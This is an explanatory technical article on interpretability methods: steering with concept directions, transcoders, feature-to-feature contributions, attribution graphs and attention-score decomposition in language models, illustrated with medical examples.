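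Steering with the plain difference of mean activations, without an SAE, raised the right letter's probability by at most 0.003 at the same layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 0.038 for the SAE version. By the formula for v(C), the two directions can differ only in what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The paper's explanation is that the plain difference includes components that correlate with the chapter but don't affect the model's computation.

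Other tests measured activity along the directions without changing it. While the models wrote long texts about a note, the projection onto the right chapter's direction stayed above the average for all chapters until the end of the 2,000-token window. In ten models, telling the model to act as a specialist in the note's field increased that projection and raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. This instruction gives the model a hint about the answer, but naming the wrong specialty barely lowered accuracy.

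In a blinded comparison, a surgeon in training and a medical student judged pairs of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to musculoskeletal questions. Excluding ties, they preferred the answer with more activity along the musculoskeletal direction in 56% of cases, which could be chance. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in activity, they preferred the answer with more activity in 76% (38 of 50).

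### Readable, usable and used

A concept is readable if an observer can recover it from the model's activations, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this distinction for a feature that responds to errors in code. The feature's activations showed only that it detected errors, so the researchers steered with it to test whether it also affected Claude's output. Raising the feature made Claude report an error in correct code, and lowering it made Claude predict the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent.

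Steering shows that a direction is usable (changing it changes the output), while ablation tests more directly whether the model uses it.

In II-Medical-8B, the right chapter could be read from the activations, but this information had almost no influence on the letter the model gave in this task. The model gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right in 6.2% of cases, compared with 5.9% for guessing. Yet just before the answer, its average projection was 74 onto the right chapter's direction and −4.9 onto the others. Steering with the right chapter's direction raised the correct letter's probability from 0.062 to 0.135, so the direction could affect the answer.

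Chanin and colleagues found a similar gap in their spelling task. Later layers of Gemma 2 2B still had features for first letters. But after layer 17, ablating them at the word's position had little effect, because attention had already copied the information to the final token, where the model produced its answer.

The same mechanism may help explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues could read disease chapters at nearly every depth, while steering in the Qwen models worked best at about 60–85% of depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering moved the answer 13 times as far in one group of layers as in another (0.283 against 0.022), although the two groups had almost equal AUCs.

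A vector that an early block adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so it can still be read long after the last block that uses it. The researchers also read the concept from the average over all tokens of a note, but steered only at the final token. A vector added there very early may fade or change as later blocks write to the same token. If it is added very late, few blocks remain to turn it into a letter, and it can't produce the letter by itself because it barely overlaps with the letters' directions. Steering in the later middle of the network avoids both problems. The researchers similarly suggest that steering works best where the model turns its internal computation into a response.

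No experiment tested this explanation directly, and the Gemma results do not fit it well. The best layers for Gemma were between 2 and 11, all in the first third of the network, although the effects there were small.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call their concept centres "circuits", and in an appendix they infer that a circuit spans the layers because the concept is readable in all of them. Their experiments establish a direction that is readable in all the models and usable in most of them. They did not trace which attention heads, MLPs or earlier features write to that direction, and in another appendix they describe circuit analysis as the next step. Readability at every layer doesn't show which components write the direction, because a single early block could write the vector and every later layer could pass it on.

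## How a transcoder shows what feeds a feature or a cluster

Researchers find the components that write a direction by working backwards from it. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can calculate how much each earlier block added to a later reading of that direction. But if an MLP added a lot, this calculation doesn't show which features in the MLP's input were responsible. Identifying those features requires tracing back through the MLP's non-linear function, and SAEs help little with that.

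### Two SAEs around one MLP

Suppose researchers train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. In a text about a heart attack, the features "chest" and "pain" are active before the MLP, and "heart attack" is active after it. All of the MLP's neurons lie in between. If input feature i grows slightly, the reading of output feature j changes by the sum, over all neurons n, of

(d(i) · read(n)) × slope(n) × (write(n) · e(j))

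The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The vector d(i) is the input feature's direction, e(j) is the second SAE's encoder vector for feature j, and read(n) and write(n) are the neuron's read and write directions. These vectors are fixed once training ends, but the slope of the neuron's non-linear function depends on the neuron's current input, and therefore on the text. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not.

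The strength of a connection through a neuron can depend on the text. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(chest + pain − 1.2) and writes to "heart attack" at strength 1. In a report on a routine chest X-ray, "chest" is at 1 and "pain" is at 0, so the neuron is inactive and a slight increase in "chest" has no effect. In a note about chest pain, both are at 1, so the neuron outputs 0.8 and any increase in "chest" raises "heart attack" by the same amount. The connection from "chest" to "heart attack" is therefore 0 in the X-ray report and 1 in the note.

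A real MLP has thousands of neurons that switch on and off separately, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many of them. One can calculate the connection for any given text, but the value may differ for another text, and an average depends on which texts are included. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing the neurons themselves, but many of the units in the resulting circuit may be polysemantic.

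### What the transcoder learns

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. It takes the MLP's input h and computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

Training minimises ‖ŷ − MLP(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, which is the MLP's output rather than the transcoder's own input. Each feature i has an encoder vector e(i), its row of E, which determines what the feature reads, and a decoder vector d(i), its column of D, which determines what it writes. According to Sawant and Krejčí, an SAE shows what a model represents at one point and a transcoder shows how a module transforms it, although a transcoder may also predict the right output by a route that the model does not use.

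In the heart-attack example, one transcoder feature could read "chest" and "pain" at strength 1 each, have a constant of −1.2 and write "heart attack". The two inputs still have to occur together, but this interaction now depends on the threshold of a single unit that researchers can label, instead of the thresholds of thousands of neurons. The direct route along the residual stream from this unit's output to the encoder of a transcoder in a later layer passes through no MLP neurons.

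The language model does not change while the transcoder trains. This training can take up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Transcoders have also become large. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models, regardless of model size.

Transcoders have several variants. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps a set number of the strongest features and turns off the rest. They also proposed skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the sparse features only have to account for what a linear map cannot. Cross-layer transcoders have features that write to several layers at once.

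### How good the first transcoders were

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda presented their transcoders at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They had trained the transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which were small even then. The main question was whether transcoders perform worse than SAEs. Either tool is useful if few of its features are active at once and the model still predicts text well when the tool's output replaces the original activations. λ sets the trade-off between these two aims. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they trained eight SAEs and eight transcoders with different values of λ. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did about as well as the SAEs or slightly better.

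They then rated 50 features from each tool without knowing which tool a feature came from, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three in samples this small, so the result supports only the claim that transcoders are about as interpretable as SAEs.

Using many transcoders at once worsened the model's predictions more. Replacing every MLP in GPT-2 small with a transcoder raised the average loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token) from 3.59 to 4.23, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 2.8% to 1.5%. Keeping the original first and last MLPs reduced the loss to 4.06. Circuits traced through many layers of transcoders therefore come from a model that predicts noticeably worse than the original.

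Paulo and colleagues later made a larger, automated comparison, in which a language model had to recognise from a feature's description which texts activate it. Transcoder features scored significantly higher than SAE features trained on the same model and data. This tested only what activates a feature. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, also tested what a feature does, by changing one feature's activation and checking whether the described concept appeared more or less often in the model's output. Scores were low in all layers, though somewhat higher in the later ones. They attribute the low scores to redundancy in the model, which would mean a single feature seldom has much influence, and suggest intervening on groups of features.

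### The contribution of one feature to another

The formula for a contribution follows from the running sum. Let j be a feature of a transcoder in some later layer. It is active if the following number is above zero:

e(j) · r + b(j)

where r is the residual stream that reaches its layer and b(j) is the feature's constant, or bias. The sum r includes the output m of every earlier MLP, which a transcoder rewrites as

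m = z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + … + c + error

Multiplying this by e(j) gives one term for every upstream feature i, and that term is its contribution:

contribution(i → j) = z(i) × (d(i) · e(j))

The first factor, the activation of feature i, depends on the text. The second depends only on the weights of the two transcoders, so calculating it doesn't require running the model. It is the amount by which the input to feature j rises when the activation of feature i rises by one unit.

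Suppose a "kidney" feature has the decoder vector (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a later "dialysis" feature has the encoder vector (1, 0.6, −0.2). The fixed weight between them is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. In a text where "kidney" is active at 2.5, it contributes 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 to "dialysis". At 0.5 it contributes 0.4, and when it is inactive it contributes nothing.

The input to feature j is exactly the sum of the contributions of all upstream features, the readings of the starting vector and the attention blocks, the constants and the errors. Some contributions are negative. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the rescaling before each MLP as a constant factor.

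Only a few upstream features are active on any one text, so the list of contributions is much shorter than the list of fixed weights. The two lists can also have different features at the top, because a large fixed weight has no effect when its upstream feature is inactive. For one feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the largest fixed weights from layer 0 belonged to features 16382 and 5468, but on one text, features 23899, 16267 and 4328 contributed the most.

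### Reading the fixed weights

Multiplying each vocabulary token's starting vector by e(j) in the same way gives the token a score, and the highest scores should belong to the tokens that activate feature j most directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call this method de-embedding, and it requires no input text. For feature 16382 in layer 0, the top tokens were pieces of surnames, including "kowski", "owicz" and "chenko". The researchers call them Polish, although "-chenko" is a typically Ukrainian ending.

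De-embedding suits layer 0 because very little happens to a token before it gets there. For later features, it leaves out everything that earlier layers add to the starting vector. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a clear failure with a layer 20 feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on forms of the word "all". De-embedding ranked "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" as its top tokens, the last parts of Phnom Penh, de Gaulle and Kaiser Permanente, but none of them activated the feature.

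The contributions on the prompt "The team completed all" made more sense. The feature received 8.91 from the starting vector of "all" and 8.03 from a feature in layer 18. De-embedding worked for the layer-18 feature, as its top tokens included "All", "all" and "ALL". The starting vector of "all" can contribute a great deal without ranking near the top of the receiving feature's de-embedding list, because that list ranks the whole vocabulary and nearly all of those tokens are absent from any given prompt.

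Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested how often a feature can be described correctly from fixed weights alone, using a method they call WeightLens. For each feature, WeightLens collects the tokens with exceptionally high de-embedding scores and adds the tokens that describe any upstream feature with an exceptionally large fixed weight. It runs each of these tokens through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature. At least one token passed for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The share was high in early layers and fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features respond only in a specific context.

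Some of the weights that fail this test are probably real connections. A layer-3 feature in Gemma responds to code that uses matplotlib, a plotting library, and receives a strong weight from a layer-2 feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word alone activates the later feature, perhaps because it also needs surrounding code. Other weights look accidental. A layer-21 feature for the larvae of insects that live on plants has one of its strongest weights from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Superposition would produce many such weights, because overlapping directions give a non-zero product even when their features are unrelated. If the two features are never active in the same text, an accidental weight does no harm on real inputs, but it still appears in a list of weights.

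The fixed part of the formula is therefore best used to find candidates for what activates a feature. Showing what activates it in a given text also requires the activations.

### Contributions that pass through an attention head

So far both features have been at the same token. If an attention head carries information from an earlier token s to the current token t, two more factors come in. The first is the attention score A(t, s), which determines how much the head draws on s. The second is the table of weights that determines what the head carries over, usually written W_OV. The contribution of token s to feature j at token t through this head is

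A(t, s) × (W_OVᵀ e(j)) · r(s)

where r(s) is the residual stream at token s just before the attention block. The expression W_OVᵀ e(j) is a vector of the same length as an encoder vector, and it describes what the head would have to find at token s in order to raise feature j at token t. One can therefore put it in the place of e(j) and ask which features at token s contributed:

contribution(i at s → j at t) = z(i) × A(t, s) × (d(i) · W_OVᵀ e(j))

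Suppose a "kidney" feature has an activation of 3 at the word "kidney" in "The surgeon removed the kidney because it had failed". Suppose also that an attention head at "it" draws on that word with a score of 0.5, and that the last factor is 0.8. The feature then contributes 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to an "organ failure" feature at "it". If the attention score were only 0.1, the contribution would be 0.24.

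The calculation takes the score of 0.5 as given, so it doesn't explain why the head matched "it" with "kidney" and not with "surgeon", which is arguably the hard part in this sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues follow the common practice of treating attention scores as constants, so connections through attention hold only for the text at hand. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, has the same restriction. A path through MLPs alone has a fixed weight, but the graphs are specific to the prompt because the method freezes attention separately for each one.

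Even so, these contributions can reveal what a feature responds to when its activations do not. Golimblevskaia and colleagues examined a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on many different words with no obvious pattern. They kept only the tokens that contributed strongly through attention heads. These tokens were either earlier mentions of the same thing or words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature apparently responds to things that the text has already introduced.

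### Identifying a feature without reading its texts

Dunefsky and colleagues ran blind case studies to test how well they could interpret a feature using contributions and weights, without the usual step of reading the texts that activate it most. They could see where in the data the feature was active and how strongly, but they could not read the text. They had to work out what the feature responds to from the contributions before they looked at the text.

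One case was feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It was chosen because it was the 300th feature in the transcoder that was active more than once in ten thousand tokens, not because it was easy. In one of the texts that activated it most, its activation reached 11.91 at token 37. A search algorithm started from this activation, kept the largest contributions to it, and repeated the step for the features it found, which led to four tokens.

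| Token | Contributing feature | Highest fixed weights to that feature | Likely content of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Layer 0, features 16632 and 9188 | Semicolon tokens | A semicolon |
| 37 | Layer 6, feature 11831 | The same two semicolon features | A semicolon |
| 36 | Layer 0, feature 13196 | "1973", "1971", "1967", "1966" | A year |
| 35 | Layer 6, feature 21046 | Layer-0 features for surnames, such as "kowski" and "Burnett" | A surname |
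| 31 | Layer 0, feature 10109 | An opening parenthesis | An opening parenthesis |

An opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggest an academic citation, as in "(Kowalski 1973; Burnett 1971)". The researchers hypothesized that feature 355 responds to the semicolon between two such references. On another text they found much the same pattern, and a small contribution from a feature whose top tokens included "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", a scientific publisher.

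When they finally read the texts, they found the strongest activations on semicolons in academic citations, as hypothesized. Weaker activations also occurred on semicolons in other parentheses, so the hypothesis was right about the typical case but somewhat too narrow.

Other attempts were less successful. The researchers failed to guess that one feature responds to economic statistics. For another feature, which mostly responds to the word "caught", the search algorithm missed part of what the model computes. This can happen whenever a search keeps only the largest contributions at each step, because many small contributions may add up to a large one.

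The studies may not have been fully blind. Layer-0 features respond largely to single tokens, and de-embedding shows which ones, so someone who inspects them comes close to reading the hidden text. In the citation example, the text can nearly be read from the table. The contributions did narrow the 37 tokens up to that point to four. But a fairer test would compare the result with the guesses of someone who sees the layer-0 features at every token but none of the contributions.

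### One feature, several sets of causes

A feature may have different causes in different texts. In their second method, CircuitLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues took 100 texts that activate a feature and listed the upstream features and attention heads that contributed strongly in each. They measured the similarity between two lists by dividing the number of shared contributors by the number of distinct contributors across both lists. If one text's list contains "kidney", "patient" and "scan" and another's contains "kidney", "patient" and "surgery", they share two of four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. They then grouped texts with similar lists.

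In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the average feature had 1.05 such groups, which makes sense because little comes before it. The average was 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These numbers depend on the grouping algorithm's settings, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that better settings might merge some groups. Still, many features in the middle of the network seem to have more than one set of causes.

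One layer-21 feature had a group of texts about anatomy. Within these texts, it was often active on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", so a list of the activating words would not have shown the connection to anatomy.

One can also group questions by topic from the start. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) builds transcoder circuits for questions whose answers depend on the date and compares them. This comparison can separate features that recur only for a certain year from features that recur whenever the model recalls something about time. The same method would work for questions about different organs.

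### From a feature to a cluster

Nothing in the contribution formula requires e(j) to be the encoder vector of a single feature. Dunefsky and colleagues already rely on this when they trace a feature back through an attention head, because W_OVᵀ e(j) does not belong to any feature in the transcoder. A concept cluster can be treated in the same way. Choose a weight w for each feature in the cluster and add up the encoder vectors:

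e(cluster) = w(1)e(1) + w(2)e(2) + …

The contribution of an upstream feature i to the cluster is then

z(i) × (d(i) · e(cluster)) = w(1) × contribution(i → 1) + w(2) × contribution(i → 2) + …

This follows directly from the formula for single features, since the product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the products. The same calculation works for a concept direction. For the disease chapters of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one could replace e(cluster) with v(C) and calculate how much each upstream feature writes along it. Their directions come from averages over all tokens of a note, so one would also have to average the contributions over the tokens.

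Doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias and halving its decoder vector leaves the transcoder's output unchanged but doubles every contribution to that feature, so a feature could dominate the cluster merely because of how its vectors are scaled. Scaling all decoder vectors to length 1 before choosing the weights w, and adjusting the encoders to match, removes this arbitrariness. The features should also read from the same layer and at the same token. Otherwise, some upstream features come early enough to influence one member of the cluster but too late to influence another.

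Adding encoder vectors can partly correct for absorption. In the earlier example, the "organ" feature had stopped responding to kidneys, and its encoder vector was (1, −1), where the second number stands for "kidney". An upstream feature that writes (0, 1) at strength 1 would contribute −1 to "organ", as if evidence of a kidney were evidence against an organ. The "kidney" feature had the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the encoder vector (0, 1.41) gives it the right activations. If both features are in the cluster at weight 1, the upstream feature contributes −1 + 1.41 = 0.41, which at least has the right sign.

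### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Three upstream features, U1, U2 and U3, feed two later ones, "organs" and "bones and joints", which form a small anatomical cluster. Each later feature has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 in the cluster.

| Upstream feature | Activation | Weight to "organs" | Weight to "bones and joints" | Contribution to "organs" | Contribution to "bones and joints" | Contribution to the cluster |
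|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| U2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| U3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

Subtracting 1 from each total gives final activations of 1.5 for "organs" and 0.6 for "bones and joints". U3 is the most active of the three upstream features, but U1 contributes more to the cluster because it has a large weight to "organs". U1 contributes very little to "bones and joints", where U3 provides more than half of the total.

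The ranking of contributors depends on the chosen weights. If "bones and joints" has a weight of only 0.2 in the cluster, U2 contributes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and U3 contributes 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48, so U2 moves ahead of U3. Anyone who reports a cluster's main causes therefore has to report the weights too.

A more serious limit is that the later features have thresholds. The contributions to a feature add up to its input, and because of its bias, the feature is active only if that input exceeds 1. If only U1 is active in a text, at strength 1, it contributes 1.0 to the cluster, but "organs" receives 0.9 of this and "bones and joints" receives 0.1, so both remain inactive. For the same reason, the effect of ablating an upstream feature can differ from its contribution.

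Equal contributions to the cluster can also activate different features. When only U1 is active, at 1.6, it contributes 1.6 to the cluster, and "organs" activates at 0.44 while "bones and joints" stays at zero. When only U3 is active, at 4, it also contributes 1.6, but "organs" stays at zero and "bones and joints" activates at 0.2.

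## From contributions to a circuit: attribution graphs

The contribution formula gives the immediate causes of one feature. Those causes have their own causes, and tracing them back to the words of the prompt produces a graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a general method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tried it on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt, their attribution graphs show which features contribute to a chosen output and how much those features contribute to each other.

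### Transcoders that write to several layers

The method starts with training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer n is therefore a sum over all layers up to n:

ŷ(n) = D(1→n) z(1) + D(2→n) z(2) + … + D(n→n) z(n)

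Here z(k) is the list of all feature activations in layer k, and D(k→n) contains the decoder vectors with which those features write to layer n. The fixed weight between two features is the sum of the dot products between the second feature's encoder vector and each decoder vector with which the first feature writes before the second one reads. Suppose a "kidney" feature reads at layer 1 and an "organ failure" feature reads at layer 4. If the dot products of the kidney feature's decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 with the organ failure feature's encoder vector are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the fixed weight is 1.0.

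A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because each feature can write to several layers. The vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it readable. With a separate transcoder for each layer, each repeated amplification appears as another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. However, the repeated steps may be a real part of the model's computation. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, and the shorter graph does not show this.

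The largest cross-layer transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output and keeps the original attention blocks. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a model whose top prediction differs from the original's on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

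They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention scores, the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and the transcoder's errors. In the local model, they fix the attention scores and rescaling factors at their recorded values and add the errors back to the transcoder's output. All activations and outputs then match the original exactly on that prompt, though the two models may compute them differently.

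Fixing these quantities also makes the graph linear. For example, if the vector (3, 4) reaches the rescaling step, the layer divides it by its length, 5, and a feature that reads the first number receives 0.6. Without the upstream feature that wrote the 4, the length would be 3 and the reading would be 1. That upstream feature therefore lowers the reading even though it writes nothing to the first number. If the divisor is fixed at 5, the upstream feature contributes nothing, and the reading is the sum of what each upstream feature wrote to the first number, divided by 5.

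Attention scores also depend non-linearly on the residual stream, and holding them constant has the same effect. The transcoder has already replaced the MLP neurons, so the only non-linear steps left are the thresholds of its own features. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of the contributions to it. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out, these direct effects are exact, but they leave out any effect a feature has on the attention scores.

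### Nodes, influence and the two scores

The graph has nodes for the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the errors. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output at one token that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It contributes to later nodes but has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues studied Haiku's refusal of a malware request in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

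Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is the corresponding entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the word "blood" feeds a "filtering blood" feature, which feeds a "kidney" feature, which alone feeds the output "kidney". Each of the two features gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The influence on the output is then 1 for the "kidney" feature, 0.8 for "filtering blood" and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the word. The error nodes have the remaining 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36.

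The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than from error nodes. Here it is 0.64. The **completeness score** is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1, so the score is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.87.

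Replacement is the stricter score because errors accumulate along a path. With two more similar features in the chain, the replacement score would fall to 0.8⁴ = 0.41, while completeness would fall to 0.85. Real graphs show a similar pattern. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. The longer paths in the per-layer graph probably explain much of the difference in replacement scores.

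Because both scores use absolute values, a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that supports it. A high score means little of the graph's input is unexplained, but the labels on the features may still be wrong.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. The results for one prompt that asked for an acronym were as follows.

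| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label the feature, and merge features with similar roles into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers merge them into one supernode because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three contribute to the same later nodes. On a prompt about digital cameras, it might make sense to keep them separate.

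Feature splitting makes this grouping hard to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. They also tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering the decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

The last step is to intervene on the original model. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which is still roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit. They usually reversed the sign of the activations, because setting them to zero often had too little effect.

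These tests provide only weak evidence for direct edges. The intervention changes a feature's output while attention stays fixed, and the next feature's input is computed with the same encoder vector that defined the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a direct edge is therefore almost guaranteed to pass. Effects two or more steps later are more informative, because by then the original model's own MLPs can affect the result.

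### Tracing a concept instead of the next word

The standard attribution graph traces back from the next word, but a concept cluster doesn't correspond to a particular word. In a joint review by researchers from several organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed graphs that target a feature or the reading of a linear probe as an open question. The same arithmetic works if one traces back from a feature's encoder vector e(j), or from e(cluster), instead of from the direction that raises an output token's score. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this for single features.

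The choice of target affects which causes remain after pruning. Suppose that in a note about kidney failure, the next word is "the", and 95% of its input comes from grammar features and 5% from a "kidney" feature. An upstream "dialysis" feature that supplies half of the input to "kidney" has an influence of only 0.025 on the next word, so pruning would probably remove it. If the target is the "kidney" feature instead, the "dialysis" feature has an influence of 0.5, and the grammar features disappear from the graph unless they also contribute to "kidney".

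When the target is a cluster of features instead of the next word, the researcher has to choose the features' weights w and the token at which to measure them. The model's probabilities provide weights only for candidate next words. The researcher also has to recalculate the replacement and completeness scores for the new target, because errors that hardly affect the next word may supply most of the input to the concept.

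A graph of this kind ends at the concept, so it can show what activated the "kidney" features but not whether the model then used them for its answer. Testing that requires either a second graph from the concept to the output or an intervention. An experiment in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* traced forward from a concept in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added a steering direction for distress to the graph as a source and looked for downstream neurons that responded to apology and distress.

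### What fixed attention hides

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows what the attention heads moved but not why they attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts like this and call their graphs essentially useless in these cases. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led from option "B" to the answer "B" but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

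Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to the attention scores. Before a head converts its scores into shares, the score between the current token t and an earlier token s is a product of their two residual streams. Writing each stream as a sum of features splits the score into one term for every pair of features:

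z(i at t) × z(j at s) × (d(i) · W_QK d(j))

W_QK is the table of weights with which the head matches tokens. The complete score also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors.

In the sentence about the surgeon and the failed kidney, suppose a "thing that failed" feature is active at 2 on "it", an "organ" feature at 3 on "kidney", and a "person" feature at 3 on "surgeon". If the last factor is 0.4 for the pair with "organ" and 0.1 for the pair with "person", the scores are 2.4 and 0.6. If these were the only two candidates, the head would put e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^0.6) = 86% of its attention on "kidney". The two terms explain why the head attends mostly to "kidney", which the earlier calculation took as given.

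For "Aunt Sally", the important heads matched features for names and, more specifically, features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed the answer.

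In the extension, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because information can pass between two transcoder features many layers apart through an enormous number of different chains of heads. With the SAEs, each edge spans a single layer, so they can calculate each head's share of it. But the edges pass through the MLPs' neurons again, which loses the linearity that transcoders had provided. The method also splits up the score of one token at a time, although the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores too.

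Two other approaches try to simplify what a head matches. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares tokens into interpretable parts and calculates how much of each score they explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Across ten attribution graphs, 90% of the effects that passed through attention could be accounted for with 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the ordinary GPT-2. This makes the graphs easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, not the original one.

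### An open library and less labelling by hand

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open implementation of the method for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open software for feature circuits had reached 2 billion parameters and needed a dataset for each task, while circuit-tracer needs only a prompt. It traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Users can also choose another target calculated from the output scores, such as the difference between the scores for "kidney" and "liver". The library prunes the graph, displays it for labelling and runs interventions. It accepts both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. People without their own hardware can use it through Neuronpedia's website, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' review.

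Labelling is still slow, and by one estimate takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Probe prompting, a method from 2025, automates most of the grouping. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model first proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person approves the list. The method then runs short sentences about each concept through Gemma 2 2B and records where each feature is most active. It puts features that consistently peak on "Dallas" in the Dallas supernode, and features that peak on "is" just before "Austin" in a supernode for features that promote "Austin".

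The method's developer reports average replacement and completeness scores of 0.53 and 0.83 on two "capitals" circuits. However, the published table gives almost the same averages (0.54 and 0.83) for five prompts on different subjects, and the two capitals prompts alone average 0.57 and 0.83. The only anatomical prompt, about the diaphragm, has the lowest scores, 0.45 and 0.79. Before feature selection, the five graphs averaged 0.70 and 0.90.

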